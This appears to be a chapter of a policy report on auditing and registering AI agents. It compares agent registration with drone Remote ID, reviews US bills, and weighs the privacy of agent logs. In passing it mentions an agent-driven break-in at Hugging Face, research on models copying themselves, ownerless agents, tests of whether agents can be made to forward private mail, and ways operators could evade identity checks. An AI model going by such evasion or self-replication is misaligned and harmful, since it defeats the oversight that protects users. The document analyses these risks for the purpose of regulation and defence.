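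On 15 October, three weeks before METR published these findings, Anthropic went further than any law required. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

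Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can end its access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

METR has published criticism that cannot have pleased Anthropic, which is evidence against the suspicion that it is merely friendly. But Gyges is right about access, because an evaluator who can be shut out has to consider how each finding will affect the chance of being let back in, whether or not the evaluator is paid. A legal right of access, with a regulator to decide disputes over redactions, would remove that pressure and also cover companies that never invite evaluators in.

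### What an audit regime would have to publish

The public needs enough information to judge the auditors as well as the agents. Cotra argues that publishing evidence and methods makes it easier to see which evaluators are competent, and harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones. For agents, a regulator would first have to publish a list of the operators that must have an audit and those that claim an exemption, including their reasons. New York has no such list, so a rate of non-compliance could not be calculated from 391 searches.

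Each audit report should name whoever appointed and paid the auditor and disclose any other business between the auditor and the operator. It should identify the version of the agent tested, its instructions and permissions, and how much of the log the auditor examined. The results should include the number of attempts and failures for each test. "The agent resisted 970 of 1,000 attempts to make it forward private mail" is more useful than "controls are effective". The report should also list what the auditor asked for and did not receive, and which conclusions rest on redacted evidence.

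Operators will object that such detail exposes trade secrets and helps attackers. The objection is reasonable for the attacks themselves, and METR did not publish its prompts when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. But an auditor can publish a failure rate without the text that caused the failures, and give the full record to the regulator. The EU's Digital Services Act already works roughly like this for the largest online platforms, which must publish a yearly independent audit and their response to it. They may remove confidential details from the public version if they explain the removal to regulators.

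A regulator would get the most informative figure by checking the auditors' work, as the researchers did in Gujarat and the comptroller's staff did in New York. Suppose auditors approve 95 of 100 agents, and the regulator retests 20 of the 95 at random. If six fail, about 30% of the approvals are probably wrong, although such a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. If the regulator published this rate for each audit firm every year, operators' customers and insurers would have a reason to prefer strict auditors.

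## Agents that never register

An auditor can retest an agent only if somebody has told the regulator that it exists. Operators register themselves, and those who do take on fees, tests and a greater risk that a claimant will find them. Those who don't register avoid all of this until an investigator discovers them, and the register doesn't help the investigator because it lists only operators who came forward. Police can see that a car has no number plate, but a website's owner often cannot tell that a visitor is software.

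### Who would stay outside

Neither the United States nor the EU yet requires AI agents in general to register, but some of the people who would ignore such a requirement are already visible.

| Who | Why they would not register | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Careless users | They don't know about the rule, or that an agent is running | Observed: employees and suppliers bring in agents without telling the organisation |
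| Firms avoiding cost | They save fees, tests and legal duties | Observed under similar laws, such as New York's on hiring software |
| Criminals with open-weight models | An identifier would help the police | Observed for criminal chatbots; criminal businesses that agents run alone are mostly a forecast |
| Operators abroad | Local courts cannot reach them | Observed with Clearview's unpaid European fines |
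| Agents with no human in charge | Nobody is left to register them | A forecast |

Careless users may well run more unregistered agents than anyone else. Blycha and colleagues believe that people already use agents without approval inside most organisations, often without the directors' knowledge. These users aren't hiding, so the easiest remedy is to have the company that sells an agent register it when a customer opens an account. The customer would not need to know that a register existed.

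Criminals will not accept such help. Since 2023, sellers on criminal forums have offered chatbots called WormGPT. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks found that one version ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model. A seller who controls the model can delete any code that announces an identifier.

The agent whose creator has lost interest is still hypothetical. It would have to earn enough to pay for its computers, and nobody has documented one that does so for long without a person behind it. Blycha and colleagues cite research that Anthropic reported in October, which found that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. They predict that unregistered agents with this ability, combined with slow government action, would probably cause "broad economic instability". They don't test that prediction, and they propose their own architecture as the remedy.

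### Checkpoints

Blycha and colleagues want organisations to admit only registered agents. An operator who ignores the register may still need a website to trade on, a way to be paid and a computer to run the agent. The companies that provide these services are easier to find than the operators, but each can verify only part of what a court would need to know.

A large platform could check agents' signatures against the register and turn away agents without one, but it would first have to recognise that they were agents. Suppose a platform has 50 million customers and 1% of them use an unregistered agent. Detection software that caught 90% of those customers and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag 450,000 people who use such agents and 495,000 who don't. Closing all these accounts would be unacceptable, but asking their owners to confirm large purchases might be acceptable. The signature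 check fails if an agent works inside its owner's browser, logged in as the owner, and moves the mouse enough like a person to avoid detection.

Payment services have better information. A card network sees the amount, the seller and the card token, and it could issue tokens that work only for a registered agent, up to a spending limit. Honest customers would have more payments declined, and sellers would pass the cost of the system on to them. An agent that types in its owner's ordinary card number would still look like the owner.

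Banks must already verify who opens an account, so they know a legal name, which is what an injured customer most needs. They don't know whether a person or a program gives the daily instructions. Stricter checks would most burden people with few documents, and about 4% of American households already had no bank account in 2023. An agent's operator could also get around the checks as criminals do, by paying people to lend their accounts or by opening accounts for shell companies.

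Cryptocurrency lets an agent avoid banks, but not always the law. The GENIUS Act of 2025 requires American issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency, to be able to freeze them. Bitcoin has no issuer who could freeze it. American exchanges must identify customers who convert stablecoins or bitcoin into dollars, but an agent that earns cryptocurrency and spends it on servers doesn't need dollars.

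The company that rents out the servers an agent runs on can switch the agent off, which no bank or shop can do. It could also verify its customers' identities, and in 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies do so for foreign customers. Identity checks would inconvenience a student who wants a server for an afternoon. Inspecting what customers run would be much worse, because it would expose their confidential data to the cloud company. An operator can avoid both identity checks and inspection by using a stolen account, a foreign company that accepts cryptocurrency, or a computer at home.

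Any of these companies could add an identity check that requires a passport and a live photograph. The check would show that a real person was present when the account was opened, but not who has used it since. The World Bank estimates that about 850 million people have no official identification, and everyone else would have to trust one more company with a copy of their passport. An agent's operator could also use a borrowed identity and a human helper, a method that has already worked. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers pose as Americans and get remote jobs at more than 300 US companies. She kept the employers' laptops in her house so that the workers seemed to be in the country.

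These checks would make it harder to run a fraudulent business at scale, since large sums usually have to enter the banking system somewhere.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would help organisations find unregistered agents already in their networks. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 9 September and cited the break-in at Hugging Face.

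According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the bill directs NIST to write standards and guidelines on how organisations can keep a continuous inventory of every agent on their systems and verify who built and operates each one without relying only on the supplier's word. They would also cover how to monitor agents in real time for hidden instructions, data theft and actions outside their limits, and how to withdraw an agent's access at any moment. Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, adds that the standards should cover tamper-proof logs and that NIST would have a year to write them.

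The bill does not require AI agents to hold a licence, so Gottheimer overstates it when he says it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country", in remarks quoted by IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). Sabin notes that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents.

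The method suits careless users well. A hospital that kept such an inventory could discover that a supplier's scheduling software contains an agent with access to patient files, even if neither the supplier nor the agent had announced it. The bill would not help with an agent that stays outside the hospital's network and reads its public web pages. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer lists Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox among the bill's supporters. These companies sell security or internet naming services and may gain customers from the standards. That doesn't make the standards a bad idea, but NIST should make sure a small clinic can follow them without buying a new product.

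Like Warner's bill, this one will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January. Sabin observes that AI bills have made little progress in this Congress, so this bill will probably have to start again in the next one.

An earlier House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. It would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* from the Office of Rep. Lieu. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day. The companies that meet these thresholds are already the easiest to find. A specialist quoted by Computer Weekly objects that the measure "controls providers, not crime", because criminals can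 run open or foreign copies.

### What happened when drones had to register

The United States has tried a similar scheme with small drones, which are cheap and often flown by operators who are out of sight. A registration number painted on the side can't be read from the ground. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began registering drones in December 2015, and in January 2021 it added Remote ID, which it calls a "digital license plate". A drone that must be registered has to broadcast an identifying number, its position and speed, and the position of its controls or its take-off point. Anyone nearby can receive the signal on a phone, but only the FAA can link the number to the owner's name.

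Operators can buy a drone with a built-in transmitter, attach one to an older drone, or fly without one in areas set aside for the purpose. Drones that weigh 0.55 pounds or less are exempt if people fly them only for recreation. Congress at first barred the FAA from regulating hobbyists' model aircraft, but largely reversed itself in 2018 as their number grew. Legislators might consider that reversal before exempting hobbyists' agents.

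By mid-2022 the register held 865,505 drones, 538,172 of them for recreation. Comparing these figures with the number of drones in use would not give a reliable compliance rate, because the FAA's estimates of the fleet also start from registration data. A better method is to detect drones in the air and look for them in the register. ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic* describes an FAA-funded project that has been combining detection and registration data in this way to study traffic and compliance in several cities. A regulator of agents would need a comparable test. For example, a sample of websites could record every automated visitor for a week and check how many carry a valid identifier.

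Enforcement began slowly. A year after registration started, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) criticised the FAA for having no way to direct its oversight at the most dangerous operators. The Remote ID rule applied to operators from September 2023, but the FAA admitted that many would find it "difficult or impossible" to comply by then and said it might not penalise them for another six months.

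GAO's *Drones* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office, reports that police also had trouble using the system. The local forces that GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID. An officer who picked up a drone's number had to ask one of 25 FAA agents for the owner's name and typically waited up to 48 hours, by which time the drone had landed. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked said this process would significantly delay a response.

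The FAA has since built a tool that looks up the owner immediately. But GAO reports that the Justice Department chose not to take part. As of its latest update, GAO had also not confirmed that the Department of Homeland Security's app for police, due in August 2025, was ready. A register of agents would need a lookup service from the first day, because an agent can finish its work and disappear in far less than 48 hours.

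Being identifiable doesn't ensure good behaviour either. The FAA generally forbids drones to fly above 400 feet. AIN's *Drones Flying Too High, FAA-backed Study Finds* (2025) reports that the lead researcher, Ryan Wallace, found "a sizable number" of flights above that height. The same study detected drones within about 3,000 feet of heliports, but charts often omit heliports, so some of these operators may not have known they were near one.

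### The privacy challenge to Remote ID

Tyler Brennan, a drone pilot and drone shop owner, asked the federal appeals court in Washington to strike down Remote ID. He argued that it let the government track every operator without a warrant, including one flying behind a fence in a private garden. In *Brennan v. Dickson*, Judge Pillard (2022) rejected the claim for a unanimous court. Because Brennan challenged the whole rule before anyone had enforced it against him, he had to show that it could never be applied lawfully. Pillard doubted that there was anything "private about flying a drone in the open air".

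Some public surveillance can still violate the Fourth Amendment, as *Carpenter* shows, but she explained why this rule did not. The rule required people to install a transmitter, and installing one is not a search until officials use it to monitor someone. Recreational flights were short and local, with an average of seven a month and about 94 minutes in the air. The signal did not include the operator's name, and the FAA could release names to the police only for its own enforcement. The agency had also dropped a plan to send flight data over the internet to companies that would store it. An operator who can show that officials tracked him continuously, or followed him into his home, may still sue.

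Part of that reasoning has weakened. According to GAO, the FAA changed its policy in September 2023 so that it can give owners' details to agencies investigating violations of any law they enforce. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court refused to treat two hours of location records as too few to matter. But a drone in the open sky is still a public object, so the rule would probably survive a new challenge.

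Legislators could rely on *Brennan* to support an agent register in which shops see only a code and officials need a good reason to look up the name behind it. The ruling gives less support to a register that stores every transaction, because passers-by cannot see someone buying medicine through an agent, and because the FAA avoided the constitutional question largely by not keeping the data.

### Where the comparison with drones fails

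The FAA could put much of the burden on manufacturers because someone has to build every drone, and a buyer then gets a working transmitter without doing anything. The developers of hosted agents could do the same for their customers, but an open-weight model has no built-in protection against tampering, and removing an identifier from the software around it may take one edit. People can also build their own drones, but each one takes parts and an evening's work. Copying an agent takes neither, and a thousand copies can use the same stolen identifier at once.

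A drone is also in one place. According to Brennan, its signal has a range of about a mile, so a police officer who receives it knows roughly where to look, and a crash leaves wreckage to examine. An agent may run on a server in one country for an operator in another while it empties an account in a third.

Agents are easier to regulate than drones in one respect. A drone can take off without anyone's cooperation, but an agent making a purchase needs a seller and usually a payment company, either of which can check a register in a fraction of a second and refuse the sale. Where an agent needs no such cooperation, registration would probably work less well than it does for drones.

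### Foreign registers

If each country required visiting agents to join its own register, a small travel company would have to register its agent in dozens of countries to book hotels. The alternative is mutual recognition, under which a French hotel would accept an agent on the Canadian register. Aviation works this way under the Chicago Convention of 1944. An aircraft is registered in one country, and other countries accept that country's certificates of airworthiness if its requirements meet an agreed minimum.

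For agents, the minimum should include a verified person or company behind each entry, quick suspension, and a way to answer foreign courts that ask for a name. The last would be the hardest. A review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that foreign governments' formal requests to the United States for evidence took about ten months on average. The hotel would do better to demand a representative in France who accepts legal papers, as the EU's AI Act already requires of foreign developers of general-purpose models, with some exceptions.

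Without a minimum standard, operators would choose the register with the fewest requirements, much as companies choose where to incorporate. In shipping, for example, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, although few of the owners live there. If France recognised a register that accepted any email address for a $10 fee, France's own careful checks would be worthless, because anyone who failed them could use that register instead.

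Shipping also has a partial remedy. Since 1982, European maritime authorities have inspected foreign ships in their ports under a joint agreement, and they can detain dangerous ones. They rank flags by the results and inspect ships under low-ranked flags more often. Banks and platforms could similarly rank registers by how often their entries prove false and how quickly they disclose names, then set lower spending limits for agents from low-ranked registers. This would make lenient countries somewhat less attractive to operators without requiring those countries' agreement, but it wouldn't affect operators whose agents never buy or sell in a stricter country.

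### How much partial coverage protects people

Even an incomplete register can narrow a search. Justice Department officials told GAO that Remote ID may help the FBI to separate drones with a known operator from unregistered ones that may have a criminal purpose. How well this works depends on how many honest operators register. Suppose a share $m$ of all agents is malicious and never registers, and a share $c$ of the honest ones does. The malicious share of unregistered agents is then

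$$s = \frac{m}{m + (1-c)(1-m)}$$

If 1% of agents are malicious and half of the honest ones have registered, only about 2% of unregistered agents are malicious, and a shop that blocked them all would mostly turn away honest customers. If 99% of the honest ones have registered, the figure is about 50%, and a missing identifier becomes a serious warning. A new register should therefore begin with mild consequences, such as a low spending limit for unregistered agents, and tighten them as coverage grows. Automatic registration by the large providers would raise coverage, $c$, faster than any fine. Criminals who register under borrowed names would still get through, so a valid identifier should never be enough to authorize a large irreversible payment.

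This partial coverage could protect people well in ordinary purchases, because the customer, the seller and the payment company all gain from knowing who is responsible. The seller and the payment company can also refuse to deal with an unidentified agent. Coverage would help less against break-ins, where the intruder ignores the owner's rules but may still rent a server from a company that can shut it off. It would give almost no protection to someone whose real name an agent works out from pseudonymous posts in an old copy of a forum, because the person running that agent at home needs no seller, bank or hosting company and so has no reason to register.

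## What registers and logs reveal about people

People who register their agents give up some privacy. Investigators can use a register to trace a harmful agent to its principal, but anyone with access can also use it to identify the user of a harmless one. Warner's draft also covers people who run agents only for themselves, so the FTC would hold a list of them.

An agent's log usually reveals more about people than its register entry does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to record an agent's inputs, tool use, outputs and reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Such a log helps an investigator work out why an agent acted, and it also shows what the user considered and decided against.

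### One day in an agent's log

Suppose a woman has an agent that manages her calendar, messages and shopping. Its log for one Thursday might look like this.

| Time | Entry | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 7:35 | Tells her manager she will be at the dentist until 10:30 | Where she works and who manages her |
| 7:40 | Books a taxi from her flat to a fertility clinic | Her address; she is having treatment and has hidden it from her employer |
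| 11:15 | Orders folic acid and a pregnancy test | She hopes to be pregnant soon |
| 13:05 | Compares parental leave at three other companies, applies to none | She has thought about leaving her job |
| 17:20 | Orders kosher groceries for delivery before sunset on Friday | She is probably Jewish |
| 21:10 | Writes to her sister, "Don't tell Mum yet" | Whom she confides in |

Some of these conclusions could be wrong, since she may have gone to the clinic to accompany a friend. But a manager who read the log might pass her over for promotion either way.

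Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, measured how much an agent's logs reveal about its user. They invented 1,000 people with 17 attributes each, and had agents carry out a travel, a health, a shopping and a career task for each person. They then gave a language model logs of the agents' requests to outside services and the replies, but not the conversations with users. Without any log, the model guessed 18.0% of the attributes correctly. With the log of one task it got 26.3%, and with all four tasks linked to the same person 32.8%. From a single task, it was right about religion half the time and about citizenship 58% of the time. Analysing all 4,000 logs cost $46, or about a cent each.

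The gains are modest, and the people were not real. The model that wrote the tasks had each person's full profile, so the tasks may contain different clues from real errands. But each log covered only one task, whereas a provider may hold months of logs. The model also almost never worked out a name or other exact identifier, getting 35 right in 16,000 attempts. That would reassure the woman about outsiders, though her agent's provider already knows her name.

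The increase from linking tasks is the most relevant result for a register. The taxi firm, the clinic, the pharmacy and the grocer each see one part of her day. If her agent shows all of them the same permanent number, a data broker that buys their records can use it to link them.

### How two drafts treat the records

Warner's bill and Delaware's plan for AI-run companies would handle such a log very differently.

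| | AI AGENT Act, June draft | Delaware's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator keeps | Actions the agent takes for the user | Business records of the test, including whatever the agent receives or produces |
| Minimum period | None | Two years after the firm leaves the programme |
| Deletion | The user can tell the agent to delete records | No exception for deletion requests |
| Who can ask for them | The user | The secretary of state |

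The Office of Senator Mark Warner's draft gives the user most of the control. Records must be kept and shown to her unless she has told the agent to delete them. The draft does not expressly require their deletion, but the agent's duty to follow her directions presumably does. So she could delete the clinic visit from the log that evening. She might also delete evidence she later needs against the provider, and a user who commits fraud through an agent could delete the evidence against himself. The colleague whose message about surgery appears in someone else's log has no right under the draft to have it removed.

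Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft, a test can last two years, so the operator might have to keep a message from the first week for nearly four years. The draft sets no maximum retention period. The records would include details about the trips and illnesses of business customers' employees.

Records that reach the state are exempt from public access, but the secretary of state or the programme's committee may pass them to any state or federal agency, to a foreign regulator with authority over the firm's activities, or to a grand jury that issues a subpoena. An agency need not explain why it wants a record, and the officials who disclose it are not liable for doing so.

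Long retention is easier to defend for a small experiment that legislators hope to learn from. They could keep most of that benefit if the draft required operators to mask employees' personal details after a few months and agencies to state a purpose before receiving records.

### Who else could read the logs

American police would generally need a warrant for the contents of messages and, since *Chatrie*, for location records. But one warrant to an agent's provider could give them records they once had to request separately from a bank, a telephone company and a clinic.

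People in lawsuits can also demand records. From May to September 2025, a magistrate judge's order in The New York Times's copyright suit required OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete. A lawsuit against the provider may therefore override a right to delete like the one in Warner's draft. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) describes how a federal judge refused to keep secret the chats of the person who carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The logs were due for release on 8 December with narrow redactions. The public interest in that case is unusually strong, but a husband's lawyer could also ask for the woman's log in an ordinary divorce.

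Hackers might not need much skill to get an AI company's logs. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was open to anyone on the internet. It contained more than a million log entries, some of which included users' chats.

The provider's own staff and contractors are another risk. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action in which two users allege that outside companies review ChatGPT conversations without consent.

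Rules about log retention would not stop observers who can learn about people without a log. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) explains how someone who monitors an agent's encrypted traffic, such as an internet provider, can infer a user's requests and lasting traits from the sites the agent visits.

### Proving one fact at a time

Those who deal with an agent cannot leak facts that it never disclosed to them. Selective disclosure lets the holder of a digital identity card reveal one attribute and hide the rest. The issuer hashes each attribute together with a random number and signs the list of hashes. To prove to a shop that she is an adult, a cardholder reveals only the entry "over 18" and its random number. The shop recomputes the hash and checks that it appears in the signed list.

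But the list and signature look the same every time, so two shops can tell they have seen the same card. An issuer can supply a batch of single-use cards, but it could still recognise the cards if it compared records with the shops.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing that a statement is true without revealing why. Claus Schnorr published one of the simplest in 1989. A phone holds a secret number $x$ and has published $y = g^x$, calculated in a number system where nobody knows a practical way to get back from $y$ to $x$. To prove that it holds $x$, the phone picks a random number $r$ and sends $t = g^r$. The website replies with a random number $c$, and the phone answers with $s = r + cx$. The website then checks that

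$$g^s = t \cdot y^c$$

The two sides match because $g^{r+cx} = g^r \cdot (g^x)^c$. A phone without $x$ could pass only by guessing $c$ in advance. The random $r$ hides $x$ from the website. Credential systems use longer versions that also hide $y$ and can prove facts about a signed date of birth.

Cryptographers have worked on anonymous credentials of this kind since the 1980s. Blockchain developers later wanted "proof of personhood", to stop one person from voting under many names. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) applied both ideas to AI. Each issuer would give a person at most one credential. The person could then prove to a website that she is human, and nobody could trace her from site to site through the credential, even if the issuer and the websites pooled their records.

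Suppose the woman wants her agent to ask a question on a fertility forum that admits only adults and allows one account each. The exchange could work like this:

1. She enrols once by showing her passport to an issuer, perhaps a government office. The issuer checks that it has not given her a credential before. It then signs one that contains her date of birth and a secret number, $x$, which only her phone knows.
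2. When her agent contacts the forum, the forum sends a fresh random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old proof.
3. Her phone computes a pseudonym, $N = H(x, \text{forum})$, where $H$ is a function that is impractical to reverse. The forum gets the same pseudonym each time, but any other site gets one that looks unrelated.
4. The phone proves in zero knowledge that a recognised issuer signed her credential, that she is an adult, and that the pseudonym comes from the secret in the credential. It adds a permission for the agent to post until the end of the week.
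5. The forum checks the proof with the issuer's public key, looks for the pseudonym among its members and banned users, and lets the agent post.

The forum does not learn her name or date of birth, and the issuer does not learn that she visited. If her agent posts abuse, the forum can ban the pseudonym, and she cannot open another account with the same credential.

The same method could make mass identification harder. If a forum limited each credential holder's agents to 50 comment histories a day, one person would need almost five years to copy the histories of the 89,000 accounts that Lermen and colleagues searched. But the forum would have to close those pages to visitors without a credential, including search engines.

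Dealing with a shop anonymously is harder, because a delivery address can identify a customer as well as a passport can. Someone with a legal claim also needs the other party's name, which Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a personhood credential does not supply. The user's phone could encrypt the user's name so that only an independent registry can read it, and prove in zero knowledge that the encrypted name matches the credential. The registry would decrypt the name only under a court order. Splitting the key among three bodies and requiring any two to agree would guard against one corrupt official.

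Allowing sealed names to be opened weakens the promise that nobody can trace the user, because a government that can have one name opened can order a million opened. Sealed names still make sense for agents that spend or borrow significant sums, since the other party may need to sue, but they are much harder to justify for agents that only read or post.

### Digital wallets in 2026

The EU is attempting selective disclosure on a large scale with its digital identity wallet, an optional app for documents such as identity cards and driving licences. Every member state was supposed to offer one by 24 December 2026, but Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reports that only three had done so by September. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) cites Latvian official Gatis Ozols as saying that practically no country would meet the deadline and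 that the European Commission was still developing certification requirements.

Digital rights groups warn that the safeguards are not ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). The concern is reasonable, because the first wallets rely mainly on signed hashes, which shops and issuers can link. However, Google added zero-knowledge proofs to its wallet app for age checks in 2025 and published the code, so the technique is already in use outside research. With the voluntary internet identity that China introduced that year, websites can receive a code instead of a name, but the Ministry of Public Security runs the system, so the state can still identify users.

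Adler and colleagues assumed in 2024 that AI could not defeat advanced cryptography. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make that assumption less certain, although outsiders cannot yet tell which credential systems they affect, if any.

Voluntary credentials may also become hard to refuse. Adler and colleagues expect people with trustworthy agents to verify those agents, which makes unverified agents look suspicious. Someone who refuses a credential only because she distrusts the issuer would face the same restrictions as a fraudster.

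### What shorter records would cost

Deleting logs early protects users from hackers and lawsuits, but it also destroys evidence. Davis Wright Tremaine recounts METR's finding that more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files around the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators could hardly have established this if the records had been kept for only a day. Logs of a developer's internal tests should contain little about customers, so keeping them for years does little harm to privacy, but consumers' logs need a much shorter retention limit.

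For purchases, the limit could be based on how long people have to complain. American cardholders generally have 60 days from a statement to dispute an error, so a provider that kept amounts, permissions and timestamps for about 90 days would cover most disputes. It could delete the contents of messages after 30 days unless somebody had complained. The traveller who noticed the expensive hotel suite after three weeks would still have time to complain. In the experiment by Duan and colleagues, a record of which tools an agent used and in what order, without the contents, was less useful to the model than no log. But the name of a fertility clinic is revealing by itself, so the provider should also delete the name when it no longer needs it.

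*Auditable Agents* (2026) raises the problem of missing logs, which an auditor might mistake for a cover-up. A provider could keep a signed note of which entries it deleted, when, and under which rule. It could also give the user a full copy and keep only a hash of it. If she later produced the copy in a dispute, an auditor could use the hash to confirm that she had not altered it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends records that auditors can link together "without disclosing more than necessary".

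These measures work best when the user complains. They do less for a woman who learns two years later that someone else's agent identified her from her forum posts, because the provider would have deleted the contents of that search by then. Keeping every log for two years might help her, but it would expose the medical appointments and private messages of everyone who used the service.
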